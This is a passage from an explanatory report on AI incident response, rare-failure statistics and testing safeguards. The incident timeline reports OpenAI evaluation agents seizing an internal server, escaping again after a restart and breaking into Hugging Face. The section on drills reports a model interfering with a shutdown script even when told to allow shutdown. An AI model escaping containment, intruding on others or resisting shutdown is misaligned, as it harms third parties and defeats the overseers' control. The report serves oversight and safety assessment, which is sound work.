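| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the evaluation does not have to stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal server and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
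| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool raises another alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin to stop the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face |
| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible |
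| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and its derivatives |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI, whose agents had caused it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it and disclosed it without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI learned of the intrusion from that disclosure and for several days treated it as another company's problem.

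On 19 July, responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes from the alert to the first attempt to stop the evaluation. That is slow for a system that acts at machine speed, but it added little to the total delay. The evaluation had already raised an alert 22 days earlier, two weeks before the intrusion, and a person with the authority to stop it could have done so then. The staff on call investigated, and their decision not to stop it was harder to avoid than it looks in hindsight. An evaluation of hacking ability produces suspicious activity by design, so most alerts about it will be harmless. If a trigger had been agreed beforehand, such as stopping the run after any activity outside the test area, the staff would not have had to judge whether this alert was harmless.

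OpenAI removed the weaknesses it knew about before the restart on 7 July, but the agents found another within about a day. Following IAPP's advice to test a repaired system for the original harm would have meant checking, before the evaluation resumed, whether agents could still get out by any route.

Containment was gradual even after OpenAI understood what had happened. Responders blocked the evaluation on 20 July, but training and use of the main model did not fully stop until 25 July. On 29 July, staff found and shut down another version from the same family. To stop a model quickly, an organisation needs to know where every copy is running.

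OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July and brought in outside advisers, under the oversight of its board's Safety and Security Committee. In the later report, OpenAI acknowledges that some signals could have prompted an earlier response and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped the significance of what staff saw in early July. The company is now writing triggers based on severity and defining who may pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart, all of which a usable plan would have contained before the summer. This account is OpenAI's own, although Hugging Face could dispute the dates given for its disclosure and for the first contact between the companies.

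### Plans for a whole country

A failure that affects many organisations at once can make all their separate plans fail. If one supplier's fault disabled triage tools in 50 hospitals, each might try to divert patients to the others and call the same support line. Somebody above hospital level would have to decide where patients go and which hospital gets help first.

Governments have begun to plan for AI emergencies mainly by adding AI to their arrangements for cyber incidents. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended revising CISA's cyber incident playbooks to cover AI systems. CISA also refers operators to a separate, voluntary playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents. Both are narrower than a national emergency plan, which would also have to cover failures that no attacker caused, such as a faulty update.

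One view is that general emergency powers make a dedicated plan unnecessary. Emergency services mostly respond to effects, and a hospital without working computers needs the same help whether the cause is an AI system, a flood or a power cut. Separate plans for each cause would also give officials more than they can rehearse. In the UK, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency if existing law might not be enough, subject to Parliament's approval.

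This view is weak because officials can have legal power without knowing how to use it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the UK government relied on public health law and a new Coronavirus Act instead of the emergency regulations in the 2004 act, and it could draw on existing public health agencies and scientific advisers. In an AI emergency, officials would need to know which company runs the model, whom to call there at night, whether the company can stop the model everywhere, and which hospitals or power stations would lose a service if it did. The two companies involved in the Hugging Face incident were cooperative, but they still took four days after the public disclosure to connect their investigations.

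A country could meet most of these needs with an annex to its general emergency plan. The annex would list developers' emergency contacts, independent experts who can assess technical claims, and the officials with legal authority to order a halt. It would also identify essential services that depend on the same model or supplier. This part is the hardest to compile because many operators do not know what their suppliers use. A dedicated law would be necessary only where existing powers do not allow the government to order a developer to stop a model, which the government can check before an emergency.

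## Estimating the chance of events too rare to observe

How much an organisation should spend on contingency plans depends partly on how likely the emergency is. The rarest failures have few or no past cases to count, so someone has to estimate their probability from other evidence.

### The rule of three

A clean record is weak evidence of safety, because a system with a serious flaw can also go a long time without failing. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

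- (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

The rule of three states that if a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. Showing at the same confidence level that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million failure-free trials.

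In the first example of this report, an AI system caused a €1 million disaster once in 100,000 decisions. A company that makes 10,000 decisions a year for five years without a disaster has 50,000 failure-free trials. The upper bound on its disaster rate is 6 in 100,000, six times the true rate, so it can conclude only that disasters cost it less than about €60 per decision on average.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% confidence level means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a clean record of this length would have at most a 5% chance of occurring. It is easy to misread as the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on what one had reason to believe before the trials.

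The trials also have to be independent. If a hospital runs 300,000 scans through its CT program ten times each, and the program always gives the same answer to the same scan, the hospital has done 300,000 trials, not three million. Its upper bound is 1 in 100,000. The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two.

### The 275 million miles

The best-known application of this reasoning is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the US research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Automated vehicles would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Measuring the death rate to within 20%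 would require about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

The test would also reject many good vehicles. A vehicle twice as safe as the average human driver would cause an average of 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22% chance of causing none.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's automated cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

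### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Waymo vehicles | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag deploys | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
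| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

This is strong evidence about injuries. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police, but the reduction would still be about 74% without that correction. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, covered about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, although Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers'.

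Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the benefit may come from modern emergency braking. This is a good objection to the claim that Waymo's software drives better than an attentive person in a new car, but a weaker one to the claim that replacing today's average driving with Waymo's would prevent injuries.

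Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports one death in federal crash records between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. If that were the only death in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, the upper bound would be 4.7 ÷ 271.3 million, or about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the national average for human drivers. Excluding the death because the robotaxi did not cause it lowers the bound to 1.1, so the classification of one crash changes the result by more than a third. The national average is only a rough comparison, since it includes motorways and country roads.

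The risk of failure in citywide emergencies should be estimated per emergency rather than per mile, because a single event can affect hundreds of vehicles, as the San Francisco blackout did. If a fleet went through ten such emergencies without blocking an ambulance, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 26% per emergency. Waymo's comparison includes collisions with its stopped vehicles, but not cases where a stopped vehicle delays an ambulance without a collision. Koopman, quoted by Infobae, warns that such aggregate figures can make traffic jams and unusual cases seem less important. In the same article, IIHS president David Harkey says current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

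### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Software engineers reached similar conclusions decades before robotaxis, for systems with much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running continuously, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

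They then asked whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from earlier repairs. A reliability growth model fits a curve to a program's failure rate as engineers find and remove bugs, then predicts the rate after further repairs. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the same trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

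Butler and Finelli found a partial exception for systems that rarely receive inputs. If a system receives one input a day and testers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to about 1.3 years. This could apply to an AI system that makes infrequent decisions, but someone also has to establish whether each answer is right, which takes far longer than a tenth of a second for a medical scan.

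Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from Bayesian statistics, in which a person starts with a belief and updates it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no prior belief about the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without a failure is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

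A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To have the same confidence in a billion failure-free hours, an observer would first have to watch the system run for a billion hours without a failure.

Debugging also brings diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the frequent faults early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation.

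In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini explained that the limit in their 1993 paper depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford. They rejected some readers' interpretation of it as a fixed failure probability, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per use. Cheaper computers had made simulated tests much more extensive, but as the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the simulator and the program that checks the results are correct.

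### Bringing in other evidence

If testing alone is too slow, an assessor can combine test results with other reasons to trust a system. Ordinary Bayesian methods can do this, but they require a complete prior distribution, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate is. Few people can justify one, and with little or no failure data the answer depends heavily on it.

Zhao and colleagues' method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for less. The assessor states only a probability θ that the system meets an engineering target ε, and a lower limit on how good any such system could be. The method then finds, among all the prior distributions that fit those statements, the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the death rate is below a required value *p* is at least

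θ(1 − ε)^*n* ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Suppose developers aim for a vehicle 100 times safer than a human driver, and a regulator wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as one. The formula then gives:

| Confidence before road testing that the target is met | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 10% | 477 million |

Well-founded prior confidence can thus reduce the driving needed by three-quarters. But if the lower limit is 1 in 10¹⁵ per mile, a value Zhao and colleagues suggest, one death would raise the first figure to about 1.6 billion miles. The least favourable assumption is then that a vehicle meeting its target would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the vehicle does not meet it.

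The method also depends on detailed records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a log that records failures of a vehicle's safety monitor but not their type, so an unnecessary intervention looks the same as a missed danger. The paper shows that even an assessor who tries to use such data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

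Prior confidence can come from a formal proof that a program meets its specification for every permitted input. Nobody can prove that a neural network drives safely, but engineers may be able to verify a simple subsystem that stops the vehicle. If they are 99% sure that this subsystem contains no design fault, there is at most a 1% chance that a design fault will make it fail, however long it is in service. By contrast, a subsystem with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each use has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 uses.

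A proof can contain mistakes, though, and it applies only to a description of the system and its surroundings. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody recorded how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. A proof that a car will stop on command also doesn't guarantee that the software will give the command or that stopping is the right thing to do.

Evidence from similar systems gives only limited support for a claim that a new system will almost never fail. If a developer's last ten products all met their reliability target, and we know nothing else, the probability that the next one will is (10 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), or about 92%. The remaining 8% chance of missing the target is too high for a system that must almost never fail. The calculation also depends on the new product being comparable with the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure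 how similar two pieces of software are. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) expresses doubt that data from earlier versions of a machine-learning component can support claims about a new one, because engineers cannot explain how the models work.

These methods extend what an organisation can justifiably claim, but they do not make every target measurable. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. In his view, an organisation that follows a standard without trying to quantify reliability may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

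### Four indirect estimates

Near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, are more common than accidents. Suppose the CT program ranks 40 patients with bleeds too low each year, and staff notice each time before the patient is harmed. If doctors judge that 1 in 200 such cases would end in a death, the hospital can expect 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years. This method works only if near misses and disasters have the same causes and the ratio between them stays constant. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the trend in "disengagements", when a human driver takes over from a test vehicle. Disengagements might fall because the vehicle has improved, but also because its drivers have become less watchful.

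Simulation can concentrate on dangerous cases. In a method called importance sampling, engineers make a dangerous situation more common in the simulator than in reality and then correct for this when they count the results. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van on 1 in 100,000 real trips, but on half of 20,000 simulated ones, and the car hits the child 20 times. Each collision counts as only (1/100,000) ÷ (1/2), or 1/50,000, of a collision:

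20 × 1/50,000 ÷ 20,000 = 2 in 100 million trips

Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce one such collision on average. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the 1 in 100,000 figure and of the simulator's model of how children and cars move. It also leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate. Waymo reports that, in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. People caused the original crashes, so the reconstructions could not include kinds of crash that only an automated vehicle would cause.

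Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates the largest values of a quantity from the large values already observed. If a company records how long each robotaxi waits for a remote agent, it can study the waits above a high threshold *u*. For many kinds of data, the chance that such a wait exceeds the threshold by more than *y* is roughly

(1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ determines how slowly the tail of the distribution thins out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/σ). Suppose 1 wait in 1,000 exceeds five minutes, and σ is two minutes. If ξ is zero, about 1 wait in 22 million exceeds 25 minutes. If ξ is 0.5, about 1 in 36,000 does, roughly 600 times as many. A few dozen long waits may not be enough to tell the two apart. The method also assumes that the longest waits arise in the same way as the merely long ones, which is not true in a blackout.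 Years of ordinary data may contain no trace of one.

When there are no useful data, an organisation can ask experts. Suppose three engineers estimate the annual chance that one supplier's fault disables every triage tool in a region, and their answers are 1%, 3% and 20%. The ordinary average is 8%, but the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) is about 4%, so the choice of average doubles the answer. A careful organiser asks each expert separately for a range and a reason, and checks their judgement with questions that have known answers. The approach assumes that experts who do well on those questions are also good at estimating events they have never seen, and that they do not all rely on the same mistaken belief.

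*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) observes that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities often turn out to be mistaken. Suppose an analysis puts the failure rate at one in a billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an error that hides a true rate of 1 in 100,000. The overall probability of failure is then about 11 in a billion, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong.

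### Changed conditions, updates and heavy tails

All these estimates use the past to predict the future, so they become unreliable when the system or its surroundings change. Strigini, quoted in Jones's mailing-list message *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), agrees with Kalra and Paddock's conclusion but points out that it assumes the system and its use stay the same. Waymo's comparison covers city streets in places with little snow. In May 2026 the company paused its motorway service because of problems around roadworks that its good record on city streets could not have ruled out.

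Strictly speaking, the count of miles starts again after each software update. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because separating them would leave too few per version for statistical comparison. It drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026. If it had installed a major update at the start of April and counted only those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles even if no one had died, more than five times the human average. Most updates probably make the vehicles safer, and Zhao and colleagues extend their method to include justified beliefs about how the old and new failure rates are related. But Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a bad repair can increase the failure rate without limit, and that only long operation without a failure can show that a repair did no harm.

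Heavy-tailed losses cause a different problem, because the size of the worst event is as hard to estimate as its probability. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rarer only slowly as they get larger. Suppose losses ten times as large are ten times as rare. Each tenfold range of losses, such as €1 million to €10 million or €10 million to €100 million, then adds the same amount to the expected loss. The expected loss therefore depends on how large a loss can get, and an average of past losses can be far too low. Knight Capital's 2012 software accident cost about 60 times as much as its accident ten months earlier.

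No method can assign a reliable probability to an event that nobody has imagined. The AI Safety Book uses the term "black swans" for such unknowns and treats them separately from tail events.

### Deciding without a precise probability

An organisation may be able to make a good decision without a precise estimate. It can calculate the expected cost across the plausible range of probabilities and see whether the decision changes. Suppose a disaster costs €1 million and its probability per decision is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is between €1 and €100 per decision. A safeguard that halves the risk and costs €0.20 per decision is worthwhile anywhere in that range. One that halves the risk but costs €5 is worthwhile only if the probability is above 1 in 100,000, so the organisation should look for evidence about whether it is.

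If the organisation still cannot tell, it should average the plausible probabilities rather than use the middle of the range. If 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 are equally plausible, their average is 3.7 in 100,000, nearly four times the middle value. At that average, the €5 safeguard would save €18.50 per decision. A small chance that the risk is high can therefore justify a safeguard that looks too expensive on the most likely estimate.

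When losses are heavy-tailed, even the average loss may be meaningless, and a limit on the worst case is more useful. A bank can cap an AI agent's payments at €50,000 a day without knowing whether the chance of a serious fault is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. The limit must still work under the conditions that cause the fault, and it does little against harm that nobody can measure or cap in advance.

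Where no such limit exists and the harm would be irreversible, precaution means not using the system, or using it only on a small scale, until there is better evidence. But waiting can lead to deaths if the alternative is dangerous, as human driving is. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) notes that releasing imperfect vehicles early might help them improve sooner and save more lives overall, but that a public backlash after crashes could stop the industry. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that society could accept a less strict requirement early in a system's life, as long as it treats this as a political decision about acceptable risk and does not overstate the technical evidence.

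Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal for staged deployment, a compromise in which a developer starts with a few vehicles and adds more as they accumulate failure-free driving, so that fewer people are exposed while uncertainty is greatest. This suits failures that happen to one vehicle at a time, but it is less informative about failures that depend on fleet size. If a fleet of 20 robotaxis got through a blackout without overloading its remote agents, the operator would learn very little about how a fleet of 800 would cope.

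## Testing and regulating safeguards in deployed systems

Most safeguards act only when something goes wrong, so a group of deployed systems that has few failures in a year barely uses them. To find out whether they still work, an organisation can cause a failure on purpose or study failures that have already happened.

### Seeded errors at the airport

Airport screeners examine X-ray images of thousands of bags and almost never see a bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection (TIP), software that adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether the item was inserted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. The insertions also make targets less rare, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

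Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these insertions, seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first asked how many insertions a screener must see before the score means much. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners instead of chance. If *n* insertions give a reliability of *r*, the number needed for a higher reliability *R* is

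*n* × [*R*(1 − *r*)] ÷ [*r*(1 − *R*)]

In the first half-year, a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups of screeners, required 93 insertions. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a low score has consequences for the individual, required 357. By the last half-year, these numbers had roughly doubled to 189 and 728, and no screener saw 728 insertions. The average score had risen, so screeners differed less from one another. They may have become better at the job or come to recognise the stored images.

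The airport also sent people through its checkpoints with real prohibited items. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 covert tests, a lower rate than they achieved on the projected images. Their odds of finding it were about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation increase in TIP score. The scores are therefore useful for ranking screeners but overstate how many real threats they would find. They also don't count false alarms, so a screener who rejected every bag would have a perfect score.

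### How much a seeded test can establish

Suppose the hospital inserts 100 wrong reports from its CT program into a radiologist's work and she catches 90. Her true catch rate could be somewhat higher or lower. With *p* for the observed rate, *n* for the number of seeded errors and *z* = 1.96, the limits of a 95% interval are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

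| Seeded errors caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

A test of 100 errors is also slow to reveal a decline. If the radiologist's true rate fell from 90% to 80% between two such tests, the hospital would have only about a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If 2% of the reports she reads are seeded, she has to read 5,000 reports to complete each test. The software must also withdraw each false report before anyone acts on it.

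The interval applies only to errors like the seeded ones. If half of the program's real errors resemble them and the radiologist catches only 40% of the other half, her overall rate is 65%, well below the interval. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) shows that the type of error can matter. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI review systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would have missed this weakness. Litvak did not measure false positives, and nobody knows how closely his errors resemble those in real papers.

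When a reviewer misses an error, the organisation learns more if it finds out whether the reviewer lacked the relevant information, overlooked it or misinterpreted it, a distinction that Gaube and colleagues draw. For example, a hospital could show a radiologist a report containing an error she missed and ask her to look for it. If she finds it at once, she probably overlooked it the first time, and a shorter shift might help more than a course on reading scans.

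A seeded error also has to enter the process before the step that determines which outputs people review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, notes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers place flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, anywhere in their agents' activity and report the share that the AI monitors and staff together fail to catch. Suppose the monitors cover 90% of the activity and flag 80% of the flaws there, and staff recognise 70% of the flagged flaws. The company then catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of the flaws, whereas a test that gave the flaws directly to staff would have reported 70%.

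### What approval and override rates reveal

Seeded errors cost time, so many organisations rely on figures they already collect, such as how often reviewers reject a recommendation. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Like a high approval rate for an AI agent's actions, the figure could describe either excellent or useless oversight. With *e* for the system's error rate, *H* for the share of wrong recommendations that officers override and *F* for the share of correct ones they override:

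override rate = *eH* + (1 − *e*)*F*

Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. An officer who overrides exactly those 50 follows the system 95% of the time. An officer who overrides 50 cases at random also follows it 95% of the time, but would correct only two or three of the errors. To tell the two officers apart, an auditor has to establish the right answer in samples of both overridden and accepted cases.

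Override rates are better at revealing change. If officers at one station override 5% of recommendations for a year and then 1%, something has changed, but the cause could be a better system, a new manager or fatigue. A rate of exactly zero over thousands of difficult cases is suspicious on its own. But a target for overrides would make the measure useless, because staff could meet it by rejecting recommendations they agree with. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily good, and recommends combining such figures with reviews of individual cases. It gives a similar warning about complaint counts, since people may not complain if they do not know how or fear the consequences.

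Very short review times can prove that a review did not happen, since nobody can read a ten-page file in 15 seconds. Long times are weaker evidence that one did, because the file may have been open while the reviewer was on the telephone. Productivity targets can also shorten reviews. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued automated demands for supposed overpayments of welfare. According to the EDPS, staff who were formally responsible for checking the demands processed many without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

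*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking defects found after review, along with their severity, how long they took to find and what kind of review the work had received. This measures results instead of activity, but recent work will always look better because people have had less time to find its defects. A fair comparison counts only defects found within a fixed period, such as 90 days after approval. This method still misses errors that nobody discovers. Tests with seeded errors, which are planted deliberately, avoid this problem because the tester knows where the errors are.

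### Fault injection

Fault injection tests technical safeguards in the way that seeded errors test people. Engineers deliberately cause a fault in a running service and see whether the rest of it keeps working. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, the best-known example, switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. In September 2014, Amazon had to restart, at short notice, many of the machines it rented to Netflix. Netflix reported that the restart affected 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers and that 22 did not come back, but the service had no downtime. The company had automated the replacement of failed servers and tested that automation many times, though a single success cannot establish how much the testing contributed.

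AI systems more often fail by producing plausible but wrong output, which is harder to detect than a stopped server. The injected faults should therefore include problems such as an hour-old input, a missing field, or a model that returns the same score for every case. Engineers normally limit the experiment to a small share of traffic and set a condition that ends it automatically. The hospital could disconnect its triage tool for ten minutes on a quiet afternoon, with a radiologist ready to sort the queue, and record how long staff take to notice. If they notice only when someone tells them, the tool's warning message does not work.

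### Unannounced drills and timed shutdowns

An announced drill measures what staff can do when they expect a failure, while an unannounced one also measures whether they notice it. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons and explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. Screeners stopped about 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 12%. Comparing this with the 79% at the European airport would not be a fair comparison of the two workforces, because the American investigators knew the procedures and designed their attempts to defeat them. Difficulty also had a large effect in the European tests, where the odds of finding an item in the most complex tests were about an eighth of those in the simplest.

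Staff who have been through unannounced drills may mistake a real emergency for another exercise, and they may resent being deceived. An organisation can reduce both problems by telling staff that drills will happen but not when, and by agreeing on a phrase that marks an event as real.

A timed shutdown test measures how long a system keeps acting after someone should have stopped it. The tester starts timing at the first sign of trouble and records when staff notice it, decide to stop the system and send the command, and when the last copy of the system stops. Delays at different stages need different fixes. In OpenAI's July 2026 response, for example, a faster stop command would have made little difference because hours passed before anyone tried to stop the evaluation. The trading halts of March 2020 were an unplanned test of the same kind.

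Few organisations publish the results of planned shutdown tests. In 2025, Palisade Research, a US non-profit, published a test of whether a shutdown command works. It gave language models a series of maths problems on a computer and warned them that a script would soon shut the machine down. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the script in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. Newer models may behave differently, and the setting was artificial, but the result supports keeping stop controls where an agent cannot alter them.

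Even a perfect series of drills leaves considerable doubt about how reliably a company can shut down its system. If the company stops the system within two minutes in all of 20 drills, up to about 14% of shutdowns under the same conditions could still take longer, at the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three. A real failure may also be harder to handle than a drill, for example because the person who knows the procedure is on holiday.

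### Crash reports and California's stoppages

Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. Under a 2025 amendment, they must report the most serious crashes within five days. The data have revealed recurring problems, but they cannot be used to calculate crash rates, because companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drove. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit data automatically will also learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, and may therefore look more dangerous.

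The reports also depend on the honesty of the company that writes them. After the Cruise collision in San Francisco, the company's first reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. The omission came to light because video existed, which is an argument for letting regulators see the original recordings as well as a summary.

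Crash reports miss harm that occurs without a collision, such as a delayed ambulance. California's count of vehicles that stop for two minutes or more captures some of this harm, but the dispute over the San Francisco blackout showed how hard the count is to interpret. It combines vehicles that need help with those held up by traffic, and treats a car stopped in a side street the same as one stopped in front of a fire station. The count would be more useful if companies also reported the duration, location and cause of each stop, and whether it blocked anyone. A fixed threshold also gives operators a reason to make vehicles creep forward just before the two minutes are up, which could lower the count without clearing the road.

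### Incident databases

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI systems in general. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, draws mainly on press articles. Someone planning a triage tool can use it to look up what went wrong with similar systems. It can't be used to measure how often systems fail, because journalists report a robotaxi crash far more readily than a benefit claim that a program wrongly refused, and nobody counts the cases in which the system worked.

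Incident reports can miss most harmful events even where reporting is an established duty, as it is in medicine. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident reports with patients' records and found that staff had not reported 86% of the events that harmed patients. Many had not realised that they should report the event.

Two overlapping incident databases allow a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose one contains 200 incidents, another contains 150, and 60 appear in both. The second database contains 60 of the first one's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is 150 ÷ 0.3, or 500. Together the databases contain 290, so 210 are missing from both. The estimate assumes that the databases were compiled independently. If both rely on the same newspapers, they will share more incidents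 than independent databases would, and the true total will be higher than the estimate.

### Safety cases and confirmation bias

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Test results and incident reports alone do not establish this. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The nuclear and rail industries also use them, and the UK AI Security Institute has published outlines of safety cases for advanced AI models.

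For the triage tool, the top claim might be that a patient with a bleed will see a radiologist's result within an hour. The hospital would support it with narrower claims, each with evidence and a note of what could defeat it:

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The program ranks at least 95% of bleeds high | A test on 2,000 scans | All the scans came from one make of scanner |
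| Staff notice within five minutes if the program stops | Three unannounced drills | All three took place in the daytime |
| Staff can sort scans by hand | A timed exercise with two radiographers | Both have since left |

The engineer Nancy Leveson made the main objection to safety cases in a 2011 paper on their use in regulation. Because of confirmation bias, people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports their claim and overlook evidence against it. She recommended that analysts instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

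The 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod supports her. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. It had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that preparation of the safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified".

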